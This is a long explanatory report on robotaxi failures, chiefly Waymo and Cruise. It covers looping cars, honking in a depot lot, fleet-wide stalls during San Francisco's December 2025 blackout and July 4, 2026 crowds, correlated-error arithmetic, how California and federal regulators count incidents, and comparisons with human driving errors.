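Most human drivers would not circle a parking lot eight times on the way to an airport, so Johns's ride is a fairly clear alien error. Johns noticed the looping by the second lap. People do miss exits and go around again, but a driver who passes the same exit a second or third time notices that the trip isn't getting anywhere and tries something else, even without knowing why the first plan failed.

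A passenger can also tell a human driver to take the other exit. In the parking lot example, that instruction would end the loop, because it supplies the information the route planner lacks. Johns could only tell an agent who was unable to steer the car. Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove into freeway roadworks in May 2026, pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the freeway, The Star reports. Waymo could give passengers a button to report that the car is going in circles. Pressing it would add a lasting penalty to the car's most recent turns. A passenger who pressed it by mistake would lose a minute or so.

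Having a human at the wheel does not always prevent these repeated trips, though. The Waymo employees on 15th Avenue must have noticed that they kept reaching the same gate, but their job was to let the car follow its route. The Atlanta cars were empty, so complaints had to come from the neighbours, who contacted Waymo, their city council member, the state's transportation department and finally a television station. Johns got out of his loop within minutes, while cars kept visiting both dead ends for weeks.

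## Honking, queues and mass stalls among cars running the same software

On July 28, 2024, driverless Waymos began honking at each other at night in a San Francisco parking lot at Second and Harrison streets, where they parked and recharged between rides. According to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*, people in the apartment buildings next door could not sleep through the noise. One of them, the software engineer Sophia Tung, woke to the horns around 5 a.m. and set up a 24-hour livestream of the lot. TechCrunch reported in *The Waymo robotaxi honking problem has been resolved (for real this time)* that the livestream showed cars arriving to park, and honking, for up to an hour around 4 a.m.

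The horns were working as Waymo's engineers had intended. Newser reports that in January the company had introduced a feature to prevent low-speed collisions, which sounds the horn when another car reverses too close to a Waymo. A spokesperson quoted by The Verge said the feature had been "working great in the city", but that Waymo "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots".

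### Why the horns kept going

On a street, the reversing car usually has a human driver who may not have seen the Waymo and who brakes on hearing the horn. In the lot, the reversing car was another Waymo, whose sensors had presumably already detected the car behind it. The horn gave it no new information, so it kept backing into its space. A moment later the car that had honked might have to reverse too, and its neighbour would then honk at it, even though each car was reacting correctly to the other.

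A made-up example shows how much the setting matters. Suppose 40 Waymos return to the lot within an hour, each reverses twice to park, and two other Waymos honk each time. That makes 160 honks, or one about every 22 seconds. If the same 40 cars were driving around the city and each met a reversing car once every five hours, they would honk eight times in the hour, all over the city. Engineers who tested the feature with one Waymo among human drivers would have had little reason to expect the noise in the lot.

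The Verge reported that on the first night after Waymo's initial patch, several cars missed the lot and drove into a cul-de-sac next to Tung's building, where they got backed up. Another resident, Randol White, posted a video of six Waymos that seemed to be stuck at the end of the street. "I would find it funny if it wasn't 4am", White wrote. According to Newser, Waymo then said that the patch had stopped the honking in the lot but had led to the jam on the street, and it installed a second patch that Wednesday. TechCrunch reported more honking at 4 a.m. on a Saturday and another patch by the following Monday, which would make three patches if all these dates are right.

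Waymo does not seem to have explained how a change to the horn could send cars into the wrong street. The patch may have changed other things, such as how the cars approached the lot. The honking may have moved with the cars because the patch silenced the horn only inside the lot's boundary on the map. Cars that bunched up outside that boundary would still have honked.

### The arithmetic of correlated error

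No single car in the lot did anything wrong, but many cars can also make the same mistake because they run the same software. This is called a correlated error.

If seven drivers approach the same confusing lane closure, and each independently has a 0.1 probability of driving into it, the probability that all seven do so is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. If the seven are instead robotaxis that share a flaw, and a closure triggers that flaw with probability 0.1, all seven will drive into it together one time in ten.

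| | Seven independent drivers | Seven cars with one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors per occasion | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance that at least one errs | 52% | 10% |
| Chance that all seven err | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 |

Since the average is the same, errors per mile don't show the difference between the two groups. The identical cars even have more occasions on which nothing goes wrong. But their errors come in bunches, and a bunch can do more harm than the same number of errors spread over a year. On one day in May 2026, seven Waymos entered a road crew's closed lanes, which put the crew in more danger than one stray car would have.

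Real fleets fall between the two columns, because cars running the same software still arrive at different moments and see the scene from different angles. Suppose only half of each car's errors come from the shared flaw, which a closure now triggers with probability 0.05, and the rest are independent. All seven cars still err together in about 1 in 20 closures, almost always because of the shared flaw, so making the cars somewhat more varied helps less than one might hope.

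Human drivers' errors aren't fully independent either. Black ice or a badly placed sign can cause many drivers to make mistakes on the same morning, but their skills and habits differ.

Two Waymos apparently made the same error in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup improperly, at an angle across two lanes, when one Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo hit the same pickup. According to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck* (2024), Waymo blamed an error in how its software predicted the movement of towed vehicles. The software may have predicted that the pickup would go where its wheels pointed rather than where the tow truck pulled it.

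If one driver in 1,000 would misjudge such a load, two independent drivers in a row would both do so once in a million times. Two cars with the same flaw could both do so once in 1,000. Assuming that both cars met the pickup in similar conditions, the second collision raised the odds of a shared flaw over a coincidence by a factor of about 1,000. Two collisions within minutes were therefore strong evidence of a software problem rather than bad luck.

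### Twenty-three Waymos behind one truck

Even a sensible shared rule can have a similar effect. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymos following a truck along Brannan Street in San Francisco. Herger thinks the truck had been parked in the second lane and that a double solid line had kept the Waymos from passing it. Waymo does not appear to have commented, and the cars may have ended up behind a slow truck on a popular route.

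If Herger is right, the length of the queue is easy to explain. If each human driver who reached the parked truck had an even chance of crossing the line to pass it, the chance that 23 in a row would wait would be about one in 8.4 million. This overstates the contrast, because a driver near the back can't easily pass the whole line, and because most of the Waymos were waiting behind another Waymo and not deciding separately about the truck. Still, a queue of human drivers tends to stay short because someone eventually loses patience and passes, while identical cars that all keep waiting make the queue longer.

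The Waymos may have been the more law-abiding drivers, since crossing a double solid line is normally illegal. The same video shows a faulty railway gate that keeps opening and closing. Human drivers carefully go around the gate and a Waymo waiting in front of it, and the Waymo eventually turns into a parking space. Twenty-three cars this cautious can block a street, while one is only a small nuisance to the drivers behind it.

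### When Cruise's cars lost their connection

Robotaxis can also stop together without misreading the road, if they all depend on the same network or remote staff. Late on June 28, 2022, more than half a dozen Cruise cars stopped around Gough and Fulton streets in San Francisco and blocked traffic until employees came to move them. Marshall (2022) reported in Wired that nearly 60 Cruise cars across the city stopped over a 90-minute period that night, after they lost contact with a company server.

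On August 11, 2023, a day after California's utilities commission approved the expansion of robotaxi service, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood. Cruise blamed a music festival in Golden Gate Park, several miles away, which it said had strained wireless bandwidth and delayed its connection to the cars.

The causes need different remedies, because a company can add a backup server but does not control the phone network. Crowds make cars more likely to need help and also make the connection to the helpers less reliable, so a company that plans for confused cars and overloaded networks as separate, rare events will underestimate how often they coincide.

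### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

The largest known group stall of Waymos began on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it can go. A few days later, Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage had caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The requests piled up, and some cars waited so long for answers that they added to the congestion.

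The best figures come from a filing to the state's utilities commission by Waymo (2026). 829 Waymos drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The company detected dark signals as early as noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. Around 3 p.m. it began recalling cars to its depot because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its taxi service.

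Waymo does not explain why the trouble began at five. The sun sets around then in San Francisco in late December, so darkness may have made the intersections harder to judge. Heavier evening traffic could also explain the surge.

The company probably had enough remote staff for an ordinary Saturday. Suppose each of the 829 cars needs help one percent of the time, for unrelated reasons. About eight cars would then need help at a time, and 17 workers would almost always be enough. If a shared cause raises the figure to ten percent, 83 cars need help at once. Staffing on the assumption that cars need help independently is efficient on most days, but it leaves far too few workers when a shared cause affects many cars at once.

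When requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, the wait grows until the surge ends. In a hypothetical case where 50 requests arrive each minute and workers can answer 40, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes, although demand is only 25 percent above what the staff can handle. The backlog also takes time to clear after the surge ends. Waymo's account describes the same kind of backlog.

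In the area, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority's account of a city hearing (SFCTA, 2026) both give the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stops as cars. There were 829 cars, which made nearly two of these stops each on average.

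Waymo also cautions that some cars were not stopped at dark signals but were held up by ordinary traffic or waiting behind another stationary vehicle. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, cars would have made at least three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings without stopping. Philip Koopman therefore seems right to say that the stalls did not look like a failure of the cars' software and to call them an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). But Waymo's engineers had also decided when a car should ask for confirmation, so the software is hard to separate from the staffing problem.

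### Emergency crews in the blackout

A count of stops also doesn't measure how much harm each one did, since a two-minute stop on a side street counts the same as one that traps an ambulance. Waymo's filing does not give the stops' durations, although the regulator had asked for them, and the company's representatives would not tell the city's supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

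In January 2026 a Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). City officials gave more detail at the March hearing. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

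Waymo's shared phone line for emergency crews also failed. A 911 dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect these callers to a person within 30 seconds. The line was overloaded for the same reason as remote assistance, so this backup for clearing blocked streets was least available when the most streets were blocked.

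### Cars blocking other cars

Bryant Walker Smith, the researcher who had criticised the handling of the Chandler stall in 2021, saw in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that a company may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if its system treats each car as independent.

If ten Waymos are lined up at a dark traffic signal and all have requested help, workers who answer in random order will deal with an average of four or five cars further back before they reach the one at the front. Those answers don't get any cars moving, because the front car still blocks the line. By the time a car further back gets to the intersection, the traffic has changed and the car may have to send another request, which adds to the backlog. A worker who could see the whole line would answer the front car first.

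Smith wrote partly before Waymo released its account, and labelled his explanations as speculation. He also considered that the wireless network might have failed, or that remote workers had suggested actions the cars' software rejected. In its account, Waymo cited the backlog and mentioned neither possibility. Poor sorting of requests could still have made the delays worse, as Smith suggested, and Waymo later told the hearing that it had created a system to prioritize problems.

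The other fixes mainly aim to prevent a backlog. Waymo can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for confirmation. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also sets off an internal alert. Waymo said it had designed the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. At 20 seconds per check, one worker could handle 50 requests in about 17 minutes, but 800 requests arriving within an hour would take that worker more than four hours.

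The supervisors were not convinced. Waymo's representatives could not tell them how many extra staff the company had hired for surges and would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into the cars' software, KQED reports. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned the reliance on workers in the Philippines, but Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. Jain's answer is plausible, since a quarter-second delay matters little when a car has already waited ten minutes for a response.

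### Gridlock on July 4, 2026

The next large test came on July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to northern San Francisco for fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. The traffic signals had power, so the cause was different. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos became stranded in the Presidio, next to the bridge. A photograph in KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) shows a parking area where more than 30 got stuck. A long line of Waymos also blocked Edie Road, a key route to a roundabout.

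Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and did not say how many cars had trouble. Many of the cars drove off once the traffic cleared, but others ran out of charge while idling and had to wait for a tow truck. A human driver in an electric car can also run out of charge in a jam, but most would notice the battery falling and try to leave or pull off the road. The stranded Waymos also had nobody in them to push them aside.

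Many people in the area reported losing phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications "can't get the help, and it's stuck", and that a few dozen remote workers can't free 100 cars at once. He was describing a general weakness, and Waymo has not said that lost connections or too few remote workers caused the stalls that night. A crowd moving unpredictably around the cars could have stopped them even with a perfect connection.

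It is also hard to say how much of the gridlock the Waymos caused. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that immobilised robotaxis had blocked key streets and ultimately brought traffic "to a standstill". Uber also blamed Waymo, and told the city that at 9 p.m. two-thirds of its drivers in the Presidio were going no faster than 10 miles per hour, which by its measure was twice as bad as during a busy air show the previous October. But Uber competes with Waymo, and its figure doesn't show what slowed the traffic.

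Human drivers caused a separate jam elsewhere. A passenger on a city bus near Fort Mason told KQED that the bus moved less than one block in 45 minutes while drivers around it broke traffic laws to get ahead. The city's transport agency said its system could not handle the number of visitors. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos one part of a "stew of bad things that led to a bad night" (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). No agency appears to have published a finding on the cause.

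Mandelman nevertheless wants the state to consider rules that would keep Waymos off the streets during major events. Such rules would prevent shared failures when they do the most damage, but would also remove rides when buses are full. A limit on how many robotaxis may enter an area with only a few exits might achieve much of the same benefit, because a shared failure could otherwise leave 30 cars stuck on the only road out, even if each one was unlikely to stall.

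### One repair for the whole fleet

An important advantage of shared software is that one repair can correct every car. A human driver may learn from a collision, but other drivers mostly don't. After the two collisions with the badly towed pickup in Phoenix, Waymo developed and tested a new version of its software and began installing it on December 20, 2023. By January all of its roughly 444 affected cars had it, Fronteras Desk reports.

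This advantage grows with the fleet. If a flaw causes one crash per million miles, 400 cars that each drive 100 miles a day will reveal it after about 25 days on average, and 4,000 cars after about two and a half days. Both fleets have about the same number of crashes before the first warning, but a repair then prevents ten times as many crashes per day in the larger one. This assumes that engineers recognise the flaw from the first crash and can fix it equally fast in both fleets. If they need a month, the larger fleet will have about 12 more crashes and the smaller one about one more.

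A bad update can spread just as fast. The first honking patch sent several cars into the wrong street on its first night, and a routine release in 2025 made Waymos across most of the fleet more likely to pass stopped school buses. One precaution is to install new software on a small share of the cars first. If a release makes one car in 100 fail each day, a trial on 40 cars has about a 94 percent chance of producing at least one failure within a week. But a trial on 40 cars scattered over several cities would probably not have revealed the honking, which happened only when many Waymos were in one lot, or a backlog that starts only when hundreds of cars ask for help at once. To find those problems before the public does, engineers have to test the cars as a group, along with their depots, phone networks and remote staff.

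## How failures that hurt no one are counted

Waymo's engineers can check the company's logs to see how often its cars stall, loop or miss a turn. Everyone else depends on records that regulators, city staff and activists keep for their own purposes. The federal record includes only crashes, so a robotaxi can block a street for an hour without appearing in it.

### What NHTSA counts as a crash

Companies have had to report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 2025, defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A crash must be reported only if the automated driving system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

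A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs a tow. It must report lesser crashes the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must report a crash only if the robotaxi was the sole vehicle involved or struck something itself.

Under these rules, a company would have to report a crash like the one in the Phoenix alley, where a Waymo hit a utility pole, however small the damage. It would not have to report a car that circles a parking lot or passes a school bus without touching anyone. It would have to report a stall only if the stall contributed to a crash, and even then it could leave out minor crashes. For example, it would not have to report a driver gently bumping a stalled robotaxi from behind, causing $500 of damage and hurting nobody.

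NHTSA left out such cases on purpose. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the limits filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi, and that minor "fender bender" reports are less likely to give investigators something to act on. AAMVA (2026), the association of state motor vehicle administrators, objected that low-speed failures can reveal systematic faults in how a car detects and responds to traffic. Both points seem right, because a hundred similar reports of scratched bumpers might be worth an investigator's time even though a single one rarely is.

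In the same notice, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses or total mileage. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency also uses complaints and news stories, and a company must report a safety defect even if nobody has crashed. Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes led to recalls this way, without a collision. A harmless failure can therefore enter federal records, but usually only after it has happened often or publicly enough for someone to treat it as a defect.

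### What California asks for

In California, the DMV decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. In early 2026 San Diego's transit agency protested against Waymo's expansion, partly because stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The commission's staff replied in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility and that wider policy belonged in a separate proceeding, which was still open in August 2026.

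The California Public Utilities Commission collects data on stalls, though it began late. In 2023 it received totals of collisions, citations and complaints, but no details of stalls. In a ruling that year, a commissioner noted that cars had blocked traffic and emergency crews without injuring anyone so far, and argued that these "anecdotal incidents" made better monitoring imperative.

Staff proposed that companies report every minimal risk condition. Waymo, Cruise and a third robotaxi company, Zoox, wanted to report only cars that somebody had to retrieve in person, while San Francisco officials thought even a record of every call for remote assistance could be useful. Counting only retrievals would have left out more than 96 percent of the 1,593 stops Waymo logged during the December 2025 blackout.

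The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024) defines a "stoppage event" as a stop that lasts at least a set time and after which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. Timing starts when the car stops, even if it first stopped for a red light. Every quarter, companies report each stoppage of two minutes or more individually, with its place, its duration, how it ended and whether the car blocked a bus, a bike lane or a fire station. They also report monthly fleet-wide figures for stoppages of 30 seconds or more, such as the median time to resolve them.

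The California DMV changed its rules on April 28, 2026, and companies must now report each "vehicle immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. Before the change, the DMV had learned of stalls only from news reports and social media, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). On the DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template*, companies record how long the car stood there, what people did to move it, and whether it was on rail tracks or in the way of an emergency crew. A separate code marks cases in which several of a company's cars block a lane within 50 metres of each other, so group stalls should now show up in the data.

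The new rules also cover moving violations. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, according to the California State Assembly paper, so the record depends on the company forwarding notices about its own cars. A company that doesn't forward them risks its permit, according to California DMV (2026).

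Applied to a Waymo carrying a passenger in California, the rules work out roughly like this:

| What the car does | Federal crash report | Utilities commission | DMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits 20 seconds for remote advice | No | No | No |
| Blocks a lane for 90 seconds, then follows remote advice | No | In monthly figures | Probably not |
| Blocks a lane for ten minutes, then follows remote advice | No | Own entry | Probably not |
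| Blocks a lane for ten minutes until an employee drives it away | No | Own entry | Yes |
| Circles a parking lot eight times | No | Only if someone complains | No |
| Passes a stopped school bus without contact | No | Only after a citation or complaint | Only if an officer issues a notice |

("Probably not" is because the DMV's definition requires a human to drive or retrieve the car, but its template also lists a remote assistant's command among the ways of moving one.)

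### San Francisco's partial counts

None of the rules on stalls existed in 2022 and 2023, so the counts from those years depend on people who noticed a car and reported it. The best known is the city's figure of 92 incidents involving Cruise cars in the second half of 2022. The city drew on 911 calls, social media and news reports in its January 2023 letter to the state, which the California State Assembly paper quotes. It warned that the reported incidents were probably a fraction of the total, because most happened late at night and many people would not think to call 911 about a stopped car. The reported stops lasted from minutes to hours.

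The reports clustered on busy streets, which also have the most witnesses, so the pattern may partly show where people were looking.

Cameras on the buses and trains of Muni, San Francisco's transit service, were another source. Their footage in Jalopnik's *Watch What Happens When A Self-Driving Car Clogs Up San Francisco Streets* shows vehicles stuck behind robotaxis. A bus driver isn't allowed to back up without a supervisor present, so a stopped car can trap a bus where a private driver would reverse and go around. The videos are good evidence of how a delay happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often delays occur.

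The activist group Safe Street Rebel had the longest list, with "hundreds" of near misses and blunders by Cruise and Waymo cars catalogued over a few months by August 2023, KQED reported. The list included harmful failures as well as harmless ones. The cars had run red lights, blocked bike paths and rear-ended a bus, and one Waymo had killed a dog.

These totals can't be added together, because the same stalled car could appear in all three. They also can't be ranked, because the city's 92 incidents involve one company over six months, the activists' hundreds of incidents involve two companies and include near misses, and the fire department's reports cover only encounters with its crews.

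The 2025 blackout gives a rough idea of how much the city misses. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents that day between 2 p.m. and midnight, up from six on the previous Saturday. Most came from calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line. Waymo counted 1,593 stops over nearly the same hours, so the city recorded about one incident for every 38 stops. That ratio overstates the gap, because a quarter of the city's reports mentioned more than one car and some stops probably bothered nobody. But transit controllers described more blocked vehicles than anyone wrote down.

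The 92 incidents of 2022 could represent several hundred stalls or several thousand. The same ratio would give about 3,500, but there is no good reason to expect it to hold for 2022. Staff had little time for paperwork during the blackout, while in 2022 the cars drove mostly at night, when few people were around to see them.

### Which failures people see

Online videos are an even less representative sample than calls to the city. Suppose that in one year robotaxis have 10,000 ordinary stalls and 20 bizarre failures, such as driving into wet concrete. If one stall in 5,000 produces a popular video and half of the bizarre failures do, there will be two popular videos of stalls and ten of bizarre failures. Bizarre failures will then make up five out of six popular videos but only 0.2 percent of all failures. A person who watches all 12 videos will learn a lot about the kinds of failure that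 are possible but almost nothing about which kinds are common.

Activists also influence which incidents get recorded. A Safe Street Rebel organizer told NPR that the group thought a cone on a robotaxi was "a funny image that could captivate people". Anyone with that aim has a reason to record failures but not the thousands of trips on which nothing happened.

Companies also choose which failures to disclose. At a conference with the state's regulators in January 2026, Waymo would not say how many of its cars had stalled in the blackout, Axios reported. Waymo later disclosed totals, which SFMTA called valuable, but the agency said the company's confidentiality claims still kept the city from learning where the cars had stopped and for how long. Collisions are easier to study. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* uses Waymo's public files to map 266 collisions in California in the last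 quarter of 2025 by neighbourhood. A similar map of stalls could help a fire chief see which stations the cars tend to block.

Errors in company data can make a company's record look worse than it is. The California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page notes that in April 2024 Waymo corrected reports that had counted too many collisions and citations.

A harmless failure is also more likely to become public when someone is in the car. Mike Johns filmed his Waymo circling a parking lot and posted about it, and without him the ride would probably have been recorded only in Waymo's logs. When an empty car fails, the public finds out only if it bothers people outside. A fleet that drives more of its miles empty could therefore receive fewer complaints per mile without driving any better.

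Nobody keeps a comparable record for human drivers. A person who sits through a green light or takes the wrong exit twice does not file a report, and few bystanders would film it. Parking tickets are one exception, because San Francisco issues them to both human drivers and robotaxis. Waymo received 589 there in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026, according to Electrek (2026). These totals are not adjusted for the number of cars, so they don't show whether Waymo's cars are parking worse each year.

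### Why a count is not a rate

A count is the number of failures, and a rate is that number divided by some measure of exposure, such as miles driven. The two can move in opposite directions:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven per month | 1 million | 6 million |
| Failures per 100,000 miles | 10 | 5 |
| Failures per month | 100 | 300 |

The cars have become twice as reliable, but residents see three times as many failures. The company's claim of improvement and the neighbours' complaint that things are getting worse are both correct.

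Waymo's growth has been close to this example. Its fleet grew from about 700 cars early in 2025 to nearly 4,000 in August 2026, or 5.7 times as many. If each car drove as far as before, failures would rise 5.7-fold without any change in the software. To keep total failures level, Waymo would have had to cut failures per mile by more than 80 percent.

Recall counts are no better as a measure. The Star reports that by August 2026 Waymo had issued three recalls since December, compared with three in the previous 22 months. Waymo filed two more in November. The monthly rate clearly rose, but each recall covers one defect however many cars have it, and a larger fleet will run into each defect sooner.

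Even a rough incident rate can't be calculated for San Francisco's early years, because the incidents include cars that were not in passenger service, while the mileage leaves them out. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, driverless passenger service averaged fewer than 10,000 miles per quarter before December 2022. The total then rose to 138,000 miles in a quarter, and to 672,000 by the summer of 2023. Dividing Cruise's 92 incidents by 20,000 miles for the half-year would give a meaningless rate of one every 217 miles. Because mileage grew so steeply, reports would probably have multiplied in 2023 even if the cars were improving.

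A true failure rate can also mislead if a company moves into harder places. For example, cars might fail once per 10,000 miles in an easy city and six times in a hard one. If 90 percent of the driving is in the easy city, the overall rate is 1.5 failures per 10,000 miles. If the failure rate then halves in both cities but 80 percent of the driving is now in the hard one, the overall rate rises to 2.5, even though the cars have improved. Waymo has added cities, freeways and bad weather since 2025, so a single national figure would be hard to interpret even if the company published one.

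Public data can't yet show whether Waymo's harmless failures are becoming more or less common per mile. Waymo says the rate of unusual failures is falling, which is plausible, but it does not appear to have published the supporting figures. California's records offer the best chance of checking this. The state's figure for the third quarter of 2026 is 4.9 remote assistance stops per thousand miles, and a series of figures using the same definition would show a trend. The DMV's new reports will add a second series of rates, because companies must also submit their mileage. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set the first quarterly deadline at September 30, 2026, so that series has barely begun.

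Both series cover only California, and many of Waymo's new cities are in other states. Texas began taking public complaints about serious safety concerns online in June 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), but these will provide another count of only what people choose to report. Neither California agency has a category for a car that drives in loops, honks at nearby cars or repeatedly enters the same dead end. Unless Waymo publishes counts of such failures, outsiders will continue to learn about them from individual videos.

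## How these errors compare with human driving errors

Most kinds of robotaxi failure at least start with mistakes that human drivers also make, although many people who watch a video of a stuck robotaxi conclude that no human driver would have done that.

Driving into floodwater is the easiest of these errors to match with a human one. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributes more than half of flood drownings to people driving into the water. These drivers generally see the water but misjudge it. Waymo described nearly the same error in its flood recall. The car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. In Reason's terms, both errors are mistakes. People also drive into wet concrete, and local news outlets regularly print pictures of their cars. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, but they would be less likely to speed up once past the cones, as Elliot Slade's Waymo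 did, because they would normally realize where they were when they saw the workers and machinery.

Human drivers who trust their navigation software end up in equally absurd places. In 2012 three Japanese tourists in Australia followed theirs towards an island and got stuck in Moreton Bay at low tide. In 2015 a truck driver using a phone map in Oxnard, California, turned onto a railway instead of the road just beyond it, and a commuter train hit the truck. Motor1 describes a similar error in Phoenix in January 2026, when a Waymo drove onto light rail tracks and its passenger fled on foot before a train came. Newspapers reported in 2013 that a Belgian woman had set off for a railway station in Brussels and followed her satnav about 900 miles to Zagreb, a far longer detour than Mike Johns's eight loops around a parking lot.

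Human drivers also block fire engines. When a Cruise car held up Engine 12 in San Francisco in April 2022, a garbage truck was blocking the other half of the street. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. An association of state school transport officials estimates from one-day counts by bus drivers that this happens around 40 million times a year in the United States. *Recent Waymo Prank, Slew of Human-Like Errors Show Cracks in Self-Driving Future*, from the local website Underscore SF, treats a Waymo's passing of a school bus in Atlanta as a human-like error.

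Human drivers also make correlated errors when they share software, although failures of whole groups of cars seem less human. In 2018 Leonia, New Jersey, closed dozens of streets to outsiders at rush hour because navigation apps kept sending commuters through them. Waymos later gathered in a cul-de-sac in Atlanta in a similar way. It is harder to find a human equivalent for the honking, because two people parking side by side would soon realise that it was pointless.

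Of these errors, long stalls least resemble human ones. When a human driver stays stopped in an intersection for ten minutes, the car has usually broken down or the driver has fallen ill or asleep. A healthy driver in a working car would move, if only because the drivers behind were honking.

This comparison is biased against robotaxis because it starts from their failures and looks for a person who did the same. Starting from human crashes would reverse the result, since people drive drunk, fall asleep and read text messages at the wheel, and robotaxis do none of that. These human errors would seem strange if robotaxis had come first.

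Human and machine failures tend to start in similar ways and then unfold differently. The garbage collector on 17th Street saw the fire engine, ran back and moved his truck. If robotaxis fail differently from people, the difference should be clearest in how they recover.

### Noticing that a plan has failed

A human driver who is getting nowhere can tell because the scenery repeats, a passenger complains, other drivers honk, or the wait gets boring. A robotaxi responds to a lack of progress only if its engineers have built or trained the software to detect it, and if a person or the software then acts on that detection. At Cruise, remote staff stepped in only when the car's software sent them a request, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

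Other kinds of AI have the same weakness. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared how people and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) answered questions from 800 PDF documents. The best agents were as accurate as the people, but they relied on brute-force searching and persisted in unproductive loops.

The drive to Zagreb suggests that people can miss the signs too, so people and robotaxis differ here in degree. This difference may also be the easiest for engineers to reduce, since Waymo already had an alert that detected the looping of Johns's car.

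### Knowing what a rule is for

Many human drivers pass stopped school buses out of haste or inattention, even though most of them know that children may be crossing. The Waymos passed because their software gave clearing the way priority over staying stopped.

The reason matters more when no rule quite fits. Most human drivers would hold back behind a rolling roadblock, as Hogan did, though he is probably wrong to believe that all of them would. The Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past.

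Researchers can test for this kind of understanding by checking whether a driver behaves consistently. A person who knows why it is dangerous to pull out in front of a fast car will wait whichever direction the car comes from. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites experiments in which autopilots passed a test and then failed it after researchers rotated the vehicles' positions on the map without changing any distances or speeds. It would be very strange for a human driver to manage a junction facing north and fail at an identical one facing east. The experiments did not test Waymo's software, so they show only that driving software can have this weakness.

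### Taking help from people nearby

Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts had filmed while riding in self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one scene in which a family of four is waiting to cross a residential street. The car slows down and the two adults wave it on, but it stops next to them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off again and they jump back onto the sidewalk. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and apologises for the car.

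Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, explains that drivers use movement to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. The 11-second stop would have meant "after you" from a human driver. The software had perhaps only detected people close to the kerb, and then a road clear enough to continue.

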